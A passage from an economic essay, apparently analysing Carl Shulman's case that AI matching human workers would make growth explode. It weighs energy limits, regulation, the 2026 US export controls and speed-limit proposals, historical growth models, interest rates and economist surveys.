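Shulman thinks minerals would limit growth less than energy, since better technology and more energy allow miners to use poorer ores. Iron, for example, makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so the top kilometre of land holds enough to make steel at a thousand times today's rate for roughly 10,000 years. Scarcer metals would be harder to supply, because miners would have to crush much more rock for each tonne of metal.

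*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that sufficiently advanced technology would turn most material shortages into a single shortage of energy. The limits on growth would loosen soon after a superintelligence arrived, but faster growth could quickly use up the extra room. A shortage of land would also become a shortage of energy. Desalinated water could make deserts habitable, and floating platforms could hold factories as well as solar panels, but both would draw on the same energy supply.

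### Moving off the Earth

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. Shulman thinks an economy that spread through the solar system could eventually use a large part of the Sun's output, enough to run perhaps 50 trillion brain equivalents for every person alive. But a two-billion-fold increase is only 31 doublings, so if energy use grew 30% a year, going from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to all that the Sun emits would take about 82 years.

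Balbi and Lingam explain that collecting solar power in orbit and beaming it down would warm the planet much as nuclear power does, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth. To avoid that heat, the industries that use the power would have to move to orbit too. Shulman suggests starting with computing, because chips in orbit could do research, and sending home results such as the design of a drug would take almost no energy. People on the ground would still need power for heating, transport and manufacturing.

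Cooling a computer is harder in space than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. Zhu and Zhu expect large data centres in orbit to need radiating fins several square kilometres in size. At room temperature, a flat panel radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of panel. The solar panels to power it, at 25% efficiency, would take up nearly three square kilometres. Cooling would therefore need less area than supplying power, though companies would have to launch both sets of panels. Rockets also release heat, so, as Zhu and Zhu point out, a data centre would have to run long enough to make up for the heat from its launch.

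Companies have begun to pursue the idea. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step", but one of them works for a company that would benefit from it.

Leaving the solar system wouldn't let growth continue for ever either. To keep energy use growing by 15% a year, a civilisation would have to add stars at the same rate, so its radius would have to grow by about 5% a year. Once the radius reached 20 light years, the frontier would have to move faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this would happen in less than 240 years.

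## Whether governments would hold growth back

The Earth's limits leave room for about ten doublings of energy use, but laws could stop the expansion much earlier. Governments have restricted useful technologies before, and Shulman accepts the usual examples in the 80,000 Hours interview. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal or gas and supplies much of France's electricity cheaply. Elsewhere, safety rules have mostly made it too expensive to compete, and Germany and Japan turned against it after the Fukushima accident. Many governments have also restricted genetically modified crops. In New York and San Francisco, limits on building have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction.

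Wiblin doubts that countries like these would let a machine economy build the equivalent of thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, when the world now struggles to finish a dozen a year. He also expects people to want more safety as they get richer. After several doublings of the economy, they would have far more to lose, and the world would be changing beyond recognition every few months. They might give up some income for a slower transition, and better monitoring technology could make it easier for countries to agree on one.

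### The weight of ordinary rules

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a written debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy worries more about thousands of existing rules than about a deliberate decision to slow down. He points out that in America carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, new buildings need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, and lawyers, doctors, plumbers and beauticians need licences. Clancy expects legislators to update such rules for AI, but only at the pace of democratic politics.

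Clancy gives explosive growth, defined as at least ten times the usual rate for a decade, a 10% to 20% chance, while Besiroglu gives it 65%. Clancy thinks no single obstacle would prevent it, but that the obstacles together probably would. Clancy's estimate reflects slow experiments, scarce materials and other obstacles as well as government action. The AI they discuss might be able to do only most human tasks, not all of them.

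A law that reserves work for people creates a weak link even when machines could do the work perfectly well. Suppose such laws covered a tenth of all work and machines did the rest at almost no cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output could rise about 27-fold if displaced workers moved into the reserved jobs. If licensing kept all newcomers out of those jobs, output would rise only 2.7-fold and then stop. Licensing could therefore hold growth back far more than a rule that only required a person to be present.

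Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider regulation "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They think governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to deny developers data. They also accept that AI's need for huge computing facilities makes it easier to control than it looked a decade ago. But to block explosive growth, the rules would have to last for decades across most of the world, while the reward for evading them kept growing.

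Besiroglu told Clancy that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Eventually a government might have to keep track of every machine as powerful as a brain.

Falling training costs make limits on AI research hard to enforce, since a hobbyist might train an AI in secret. Limits on the construction needed for rapid growth would be much easier to enforce, because nobody can secretly double a country's steel mills and power stations.

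Besiroglu also fears that the people who profit from AI would shape the rules, since they could suppress protests with AI's help and build data centres far from cities. Clancy replies that such predictions already assume very powerful AI. That assumption holds in this scenario, but the owners would still need permission to build before they had much wealth to use.

### A delay or a smaller economy

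Restrictions that look equally severe can have very different effects. In Cunningham's example of slow adoption, potential output doubles every year, and actual output eventually settles at about 7% of it. But potential output was at that level just under four years earlier, so the economy follows the same path with a delay of just under four years.

The result changes once potential output stops growing. The table is based on the assumption that potential output doubles every year until it reaches 1,000 times today's output, roughly the most the energy ceiling would allow.

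| Restriction | Time until output is 100 times today's | Final output, relative to today's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 1,000 times |
| A five-year ban, then nothing | 11.6 years | 1,000 times |
| Rules that keep output at a tenth of its potential | 10 years | 100 times |
| A cap of 10% on annual growth | 48 years | 1,000 times |
| Licences that reserve a tenth of all work for the people already doing it | never | 2.7 times |

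Only the last two would prevent a long period of explosive growth, and even the 10% cap would allow growth at three times the present rate. Cunningham expects the incentive to evade regulation, or even to secede, to become extremely strong. Under the cap, potential output after ten years would be nearly 400 times permitted output, a greater loss than any government has ever had to defend.

### One permissive country

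Shulman mainly replies to the comparison with nuclear power by arguing that a single permissive country could capture most of the gains from a machine economy. France built many reactors, but it couldn't power the world, and its electricity wasn't ten times cheaper than coal power. Other countries therefore lost little by refusing to follow. A machine economy could keep growing wherever a government allowed it, then expand into its trading partners' territory, the oceans and space. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering businesses favourable conditions. He thinks it would accept a machine economy's factories if they could raise its income a hundredfold, and that stricter countries would then change their rules.

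The UAE produces about half a per cent of world output. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would pass 30% after six or seven years. After ten, the UAE alone would produce five times as much as the whole world does now.

The UAE would run out of land for solar panels before it could make the world economy explode. Covering the whole country with panels of 25% efficiency would yield about 5 terawatts, a quarter of the world's present energy use. If the UAE used as much energy per dollar of output as the world does on average, its economy would reach that limit after five or six doublings, when the world economy would be growing at only about 20% a year. Saudi Arabia has about 25 times as much land and could go much further. A single permissive country would therefore have to be large, or have neighbours that cooperate, to cause explosive growth.

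A permissive country would also need chips. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, largely in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and mostly American designs. If the Taiwanese, Dutch and American governments agreed to block sales, the country couldn't simply buy the chips.

How long a refusal would work depends on how efficient AI had become. If one chip could do the work of one top engineer, 100,000 chips could put in as many hours as about 440,000 full-time engineers, and a country that had them could start designing its own chip industry. Those chips would be about half a per cent of the AI chips shipped by late 2025, so the three governments would have to account for nearly every chip. If matching each engineer took ten chips, the governments' task would be easier. Either way, the country would still have to build and adjust the factories.

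From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of key industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did little to slow the spread of industry. Advanced chips are far harder to copy than spinning machines, so controls on them would probably work for longer, but the British case gives little reason to think they would work for ever.

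### Rivalry and agreement between great powers

Military rivalry makes it more dangerous to hold back AI than it was to hold back nuclear power. Shulman points out that no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. But all the great powers built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, and a machine economy would offer a comparable military advantage along with enormous wealth. If two countries started with equal output and one doubled its output every year while the other grew at 3%, the first would be ten times as large after three and a half years and 1,000 times as large after a little over ten.

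Erdil and Besiroglu also think nuclear arms control is the better model. Governments cooperate on it, but imperfectly, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

Concentrated chip supply weakens the argument that rivalry would stop governments from holding growth back. A country that could deny its rivals chips could slow down with less risk of being overtaken, at least while its lead lasted. Concentrated supply would also make an agreement to slow down easier, because fewer countries would have to sign and inspectors would know which factories to watch. These advantages would shrink once rivals could make advanced chips themselves.

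Shulman concedes that "a significant slowdown" is possible if the great powers can agree on ways to limit their fear of one another's military growth. He also finds the fastest possible expansion frightening. With elections every four or five years, he says, so much would change between votes that it would be as though a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today. But people who wanted to go fast would appeal to the same fears, warning of what would happen if another country went faster. Voters might also refuse to wait for cures that a little more growth could bring. Shulman gives no probability for an agreement and says he would happily argue over whether it was 10% or 90%.

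The slowdown he describes as tolerable, from doubling every month to doubling every year, would still leave growth at more than three times the threshold for explosive growth. To prevent explosive growth, the great powers would have to keep the doubling time above 2.6 years. An agreement designed to avoid war or loss of control over AI might not slow growth nearly that much.

### What governments did in 2026

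In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could take an AI off the market. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a 12 June letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models the same day and that the government hadn't published the order. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

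The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers in every permissive country had lost access at once, so a country that wanted to host a machine economy would need its own copy of the software. But the episode lasted less than three weeks, and officials acted because of security concerns about models that did only a tiny share of the world's work. It is weak evidence about whether they would give up a doubling of national income.

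The November rule on chips closes a gap in earlier controls, which had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. Since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure in Congress for tighter controls, after allegations that a data centre company in Singapore had helped to provide restricted chips to China. The rule is good evidence of rivalry and of American willingness to use chip supply as a weapon, but it isn't evidence that the United States would slow its own growth.

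Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a slowdown at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, and that progress would "still seem fast". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In it he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He shares Shulman's view of rivalry but wants less speed, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

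The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build better ones. Anthropic has adopted 14 days and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If very powerful AI were six model generations away, waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These delays are like the ban in the second row of the table, only shorter, and they apply to AI research rather than to factories or power stations. Amodei might want much stricter limits for AI that met the premise.

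President Trump has taken the opposite view, saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord he signed with technology companies in September commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban "superintelligence", which they define to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition covers AI that matches the most productive people, so an effective ban would keep American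 companies from ever building it, rather than slow the growth that followed.

The public would support stricter rules, but the president could veto them. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House.

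Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres, and that 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. These votes show that people will block AI's physical infrastructure when they expect to bear the costs and see little of the gain.

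Towns could gain far more if AI matched the most productive people on a brain's energy supply. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50 million minds at 20 watts each, if all its power went to computing. Even if their work sold for only 10 cents an hour, it would bring in about $44 billion a year, and a 1% local tax would raise about $440 million. Many towns would find that hard to refuse, and a company that one town turned away could try the next. But the November votes suggest that residents would keep objecting unless they shared in the gain with the owners of the machines.

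## The objection that it sounds too crazy

Some people find no fault in any step of Shulman's argument and still don't believe the conclusion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin calls it a cool story that "sounds completely whack" and says listeners might reasonably expect a more boring future. Surprise alone doesn't refute the argument, but there is also evidence for doubt. Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how similar claims or trends have turned out rather than by its own argument, and claims that the economy is about to change beyond recognition have a poor record.

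American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. Predictions that machines would leave people with little to do have also failed repeatedly. Shulman mentions that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they have, and that governments have since worried several times about mass unemployment from automation.

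Forecasts from curves have done no better. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it forwards. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which was last month. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they chose the date as a joke. Still, the curve fitted the past well and went wrong within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

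A long argument can also fail without any one step looking wrong. Shulman's forecast requires machines to be cheap enough, factories to copy themselves quickly, governments to allow it and people to keep wanting more. If each step in an argument independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 59% for five steps and 35% for ten.

This arithmetic gives too low a probability where one step can replace another. Either machines multiplying or machines improving technology could be enough to make growth explode. Shulman's argument also doesn't depend on some steps that listeners assume are necessary. Wiblin suggests that extra intelligence might bring sharply diminishing returns, as it does in weather forecasting. Shulman agrees that an economy a trillion times larger might predict storms only about a week further ahead. But his argument mostly depends on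 having more machines of roughly human ability. Japan, for example, produces far more than Singapore because it has many times as many people.

### What 150 steady years can rule out

The steady 2% growth of the last 150 years is weak evidence about whether Shulman is right that AI meeting the premise would make growth explode. No such AI existed, so growth would have been the same whether he is right or wrong. The 2% is good evidence that inventions don't raise growth for long when they take over only some of people's tasks. It is also a reason to doubt anyone who says that the next invention will be different.

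The steady growth trend is evidence against the claim that such AI would make the economy explode only if whatever kept growth steady would still limit it once machines could do everything. Ideas might keep getting harder to find, or companies might keep adopting new methods slowly. But we can't learn from the trend how strong those forces would be in that world.

Someone who distrusts every growth model might still try to forecast from the record alone. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have. After N years without explosive growth, the chance of at least one such year in the next n is

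n / (N + n + 1)

Counting only the last 150 years gives a 33% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Counting every year since 10,000 BC, where Roodman's estimates of world output begin, gives 0.6%. The rule treats all years alike, although a year with machines that can do every job would be unlike any before it. Davidson argues that even someone who trusts no theory of why growth sped up in the past, or why it has been roughly constant since 1900, should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up a great deal before.

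Anyone who thinks explosive growth is very unlikely must also think either that AI meeting the premise is unlikely to arrive or that it is unlikely to cause an explosion. Someone who gives explosive growth a 0.6% chance by 2100, and such AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, must think the AI would have at most a 1.2% chance of setting off an explosion before 2100. That is a strong claim about economics, and it needs economic reasons to support it.

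Disbelief does have a proper use against a conditional argument, which is to allow for mistakes that nobody has noticed. Calculations in this field do contain mistakes, such as the unit error that put Bara's date for automating physical work decades too late. Say the arguments make explosive growth 90% likely, given the premise, but there is a 30% chance that they contain a serious flaw, in which case the figure is only 10%. Then the overall chance is

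0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%

The chance of a serious flaw would have to be nearly 90% to bring the result down to 20%. The possibility of hidden errors should make people noticeably less sure of Shulman's conclusion, but it justifies dismissing the conclusion only if they are nearly certain that the argument is broken.

### Growth has sped up before

Shulman replies to Wiblin that the historical record is much less boring than the last 150 years suggest. World output once took something like a thousand years to double and now takes a couple of decades. To people who balk at a thousandfold increase in construction, he answers that one has already happened, as humanity went from about 10 million people with stone hand axes to 8 billion with an enormous quantity of things. He thinks it would be more surprising if the acceleration had stopped for good, especially since we know from living things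 that much faster copying is possible.

We can check this against population estimates by the economist Michael Kremer, which DeLong (1998) reports. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so output grew at roughly the same pace as population. The last column assumes that 50% more people were alive in the year 1 than Kremer estimates.

| Period | World population | Time to double | Time to double with a larger population in year 1 |
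|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,670 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 1,130 years | 2,030 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 330 years | 330 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 140 years | 140 years |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1.2 billion to 2.5 billion | 94 years | 94 years |

World output has grown faster than population since then and doubled between 2000 and 2019, so Shulman's broad claim is right. Researchers disagree about how growth accelerated, and that determines whether the past is any guide to the next change.

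#### Sudden jumps

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with switches between them. In the version Hanson prefers, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years. Each switch made growth more than 100 times as fast. If the next switch were similar, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 revision, Hanson describes a doubling time measured in days. If such a switch became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than it had in the previous two million.

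Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. That is a fair answer to someone who objects only because the forecast is surprising, but it is weak support for any particular number. Hanson has only two earlier switches in economic growth to work from, plus a third from the growth of animal brains. Another version of his model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The method also gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next switch, but no switch happened in either year.

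Growth since 2000 has been slower than Hanson's preferred version implied. In that version, growth was rising toward about 12% a year, so the economy's doubling time, which Hanson put at roughly 15 years when writing, should have shortened. Instead the economy took 19 years to double after 2000, and it would take about 21 at the IMF's recent growth rate.

#### Steady acceleration

Roodman fits a single model to world output since 10,000 BC, in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, with random setbacks such as plagues. Output starts at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people at $400 each) and reaches $74 trillion in 2019. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, because a model that predicts infinite output must leave out something that would eventually matter. When Roodman added natural resources that growth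 could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the economy is unstable in the long run, so people should take both very fast growth and disaster seriously.

In Roodman's own tests, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the model's simulations from earlier data, so industrial growth arrived more suddenly than steady acceleration would predict. Growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted, and the gap has widened since Roodman wrote. The fitted curve implies growth of about 9% a year by now and nearly 20% by 2037, but actual growth is a little over 3%. This should lower confidence in any forecast of an explosion that rests only on the curve.

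#### How little anyone knows about ancient growth

Both models rely on very rough numbers. Asterisk's *GDP* describes how two historians, Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen, used scattered observations to estimate the Roman economy at 50 million tons of wheat a year, or 680 kilograms per person. If subsistence is 390 kilograms, worth $400, the average Roman had about $700. Population estimates are no more reliable. Roodman quotes the compilers of a widely used atlas of world population, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Several published series agree with one another, but DeLong warns that this doesn't make them correct.

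Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. After comparing several datasets, including archaeological ones, Garfinkel found very little support for the idea that growth accelerated steadily before modern times. A single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. The case for steady acceleration is also fragile. As the table's last column shows, if the year 1 estimate is too low by a third, growth slowed after that year.

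In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are probably useless. He still prefers steady acceleration to a series of jumps, because it has fewer numbers to adjust and fits the period since 1500 much better, which is the only period with reliable data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that its conclusions don't depend much on the estimates before 10,000 BC. Holden Karnofsky's *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats the shape of past growth as unsettled, but treats it as beyond dispute that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest ever. Karnofsky asks whether, if a new kind of growth began then, another could begin later.

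Growth can change speed, but past changes were much slower than the one Shulman expects. The economy's doubling time fell from about 330 years to 94 over several generations, while he imagines it falling from 20 years to less than one within perhaps a decade. Part of the explanation is that the human population can't double in less than about 18 years. Shulman notes that this limit didn't matter when technology took a thousand years to double output, but it matters once output can double in 20, and robots don't have it. The mechanism behind past growth is therefore better support than extrapolating any growth curve for the claim that AI matching the most productive people would make the economy explode. The slow growth of recent decades is evidence against those extrapolations, but only weak evidence against the mechanism.

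Shulman also points to the size of the change, since AI that met the premise would take the world from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to billions and eventually trillions. He thinks it would be strange if growth then stayed much the same, and that prediction does deserve some incredulity too. But a huge increase in researchers doesn't guarantee fast growth. At the return to research estimated for the American economy, a thousand times as much research would eventually make technology about nine times as productive, the same gain as 110 years of growth at 2%. Growth would be explosive if that took eight years, but if slow experiments spread it over 50 years, technology would improve by 4.5% a year.

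### Why growth isn't rising yet

Wiblin raises a related doubt. If AI is going to transform the economy by 2030 or 2040, growth should already be climbing, and perhaps should have been for decades as computers improved. But growth in rich countries has been flat or falling.

Shulman answers that until recently the world's computers did very little computing compared with its brains. Even if each H100 chip matches a human brain, adding 10 million of them a year to a world of 8 billion people raises its total brainpower by about an eighth of one per cent a year. Earlier computers were closer to ants' brains in computing power, and nobody would expect doubling the number of ants to double the economy. Those computers also ran much less efficient software and could do only a few tasks.

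The argument still holds in 2026, but it will weaken as computing power grows. If one AI chip matches one brain, the 20 million or so that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025 would equal 0.25% of humanity's brains, or 0.025% if a brain needs ten chips. Computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, AI chips would match all human brains by about 2032 at one chip per brain, or 2034 at ten. If the economy were still growing at 3% a year after that, Shulman would have to attribute the slow growth to the software.

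Wiblin also asks why growth wouldn't pick up at least a little once AI could do half of all tasks. One reason, which he suggests later and Shulman accepts, is that human managers take a long time to work out how to use AI. Once AI could manage a company better than people, owners could let it decide how to use AI, and adoption might speed up abruptly. Computing would also go first to the best-paid work and reach ordinary jobs later. This plausibly explains why the change could come late and quickly, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since slow growth would be consistent with it until shortly before the explosion.

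AI's measurable effect on the economy so far comes mostly from building data centres. Fortune (2025) reports that the economist Jason Furman found that spending on information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman added that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the boom, and that growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of the boom's contribution.

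The 92% figure overstates the boom's importance, because companies import much of the equipment and GDP excludes imports. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from November 2026, estimates that data centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far, which is less than two months of ordinary growth. Including the stock market boom that accompanied it, the estimate is about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

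The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reaches a similar view in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but a San Francisco Fed measure that subtracts the effects of extra equipment and of working people and machines harder grew by only 0.07%. One year of this measure can easily mislead, but it shows no sign of AI speeding up the whole economy.

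None of this tells us much about AI that meets the premise, which nobody has built, but it is evidence against the claim that the explosion has already begun. The computer industry's revenue would be a better early sign. Shulman expects it to start rising almost as fast as the amount of computing as AI becomes able to replace people. If each doubling of computing still added only a fifth of a doubling to revenue, we would have good reason to doubt his theory well before 2034.

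### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so long-term interest rates offer another check. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and companies that expect to double their factories every year want to borrow heavily. Both would push interest rates up. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). Long-term rates were low, so they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

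A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θ × g

where g is the growth rate of people's consumption, ρ (rho) measures their impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Now suppose that consumption might start growing by 30% a year in 20 years' time. The table gives the rate on a 30-year loan.

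| Chance that investors give to the explosion | Interest rate on a 30-year loan, after inflation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

Inflation-protected 30-year US bonds paid about 2.5% above inflation in 2025. That rate would probably be higher if most investors shared Shulman's view that the transition will more likely than not begin by about 2044. Investors could still see a 10% chance of it, because that would add less than half a percentage point to the rate, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing.

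We also can't tell from low interest rates whether investors doubt that the AI will arrive soon or doubt that it would make growth explode. Investors who were sure that growth would explode once the AI existed, but expected the AI in 2070, would accept the same low rates as investors who thought the whole idea absurd. Investors might also expect a few shareholders to receive the gains, in which case most savers would have no reason to expect to become richer.

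### What economists expect

Unlike interest rates, a survey can show what people would expect if the AI arrived. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Everyone forecast American economic growth in 2030 and 2050, first on their own view of how AI would develop, and then under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario.

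In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that laws or customs might delay its use.

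The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. Given their own views of AI, the economists typically expected growth of 2.5% a year. Under rapid progress, the typical forecast for 2050 rose to 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates in its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that this would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing 30% a year becomes 190 times as large.

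The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the future they expected. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of growth above 7%. They gave the scenario a 14% chance, so the probability of growth above 7% by that route is between 1% and 2%. Shulman puts the chance of a transition starting by 2044 at more than 50%.

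Respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Some economists expected human labour to hold some industries back. Others pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, or that power stations, chips and data centres take years to build. Some mentioned ageing populations and trade wars. Several took the outside view and doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 tended to write about scientific breakthroughs. A few wondered whether American GDP would still mean anything, since part of the economy might be in space or the United States might no longer exist.

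### Which AI economists have in mind

Shulman thinks economists' scepticism comes largely from habits that serve them well elsewhere. They have spent generations teaching that machines don't cause lasting unemployment, because people who lose one job move to another and total output rises. The claim that AI will do every job sounds to them like the same mistake, so they reject it before noticing that AI would also do the jobs people would move to. They also tend to draw lessons from the last few decades instead of the last few thousand years, and few have spent much time on the question.

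He finds this ironic, because economists' own models predict explosive growth once investment can produce labour. As the technology improves and the hypothetical becomes less remote, he expects economists to stop picturing something close to current AI.

Some well-known estimates concern AI weaker than the most productive people. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1% in total over a decade. Karger and colleagues explain that this covered near-term adoption, and that Acemoglu judged most of the tasks AI could affect to be of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, about ten times as much. Acemoglu's estimate also predates the AI agents that now work through software tasks lasting hours.

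Economists can defend their choice to study partial automation. Every wave of automation so far has been partial, including those that people at the time described as total. A forecaster of the next ten years should study the AI that companies will have in that time, and it may not have every human skill in any of those years. Even people who accept that AI with every skill would make the economy explode expect a wait. Ege Erdil, who with Besiroglu wrote the review that Shulman recommends, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026. If that is right, the world has another 14 years or so of partial automation, when weak links matter most.

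But doubting the premise is a reason to forecast low growth overall, and it gives no reason to forecast low growth once the AI is assumed. If economists were sceptical mainly because they pictured weak AI, their forecasts should have jumped when the survey by Karger and colleagues described strong AI in detail, but they rose by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement.

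Shulman could reply that the scenario falls short of the premise in two ways. It covers only most tasks, so a respondent could still expect the tasks left to people to limit growth, as some economists did in their explanations. It also assumes only that AI is as cheap as a human worker, whereas a mind running on 20 watts would use a fraction of a cent of electricity an hour. That difference matters because a machine that costs as much as the wage it saves leaves no surplus to pay for more machines.

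Both gaps would probably narrow between 2030 and 2050. The AI in the scenario can do years of research in days, so it should be able to make itself cheaper and learn many of the missing tasks within 20 years. The earlier arithmetic gave growth of 11.5% a year with a machine worker that costs $50,000 and does only an average person's job for the same hours. An economist who expects 3.5% growth in 2050 has to believe that such machines will still be expensive, that some essential work will still need people, or that governments will have blocked their use.
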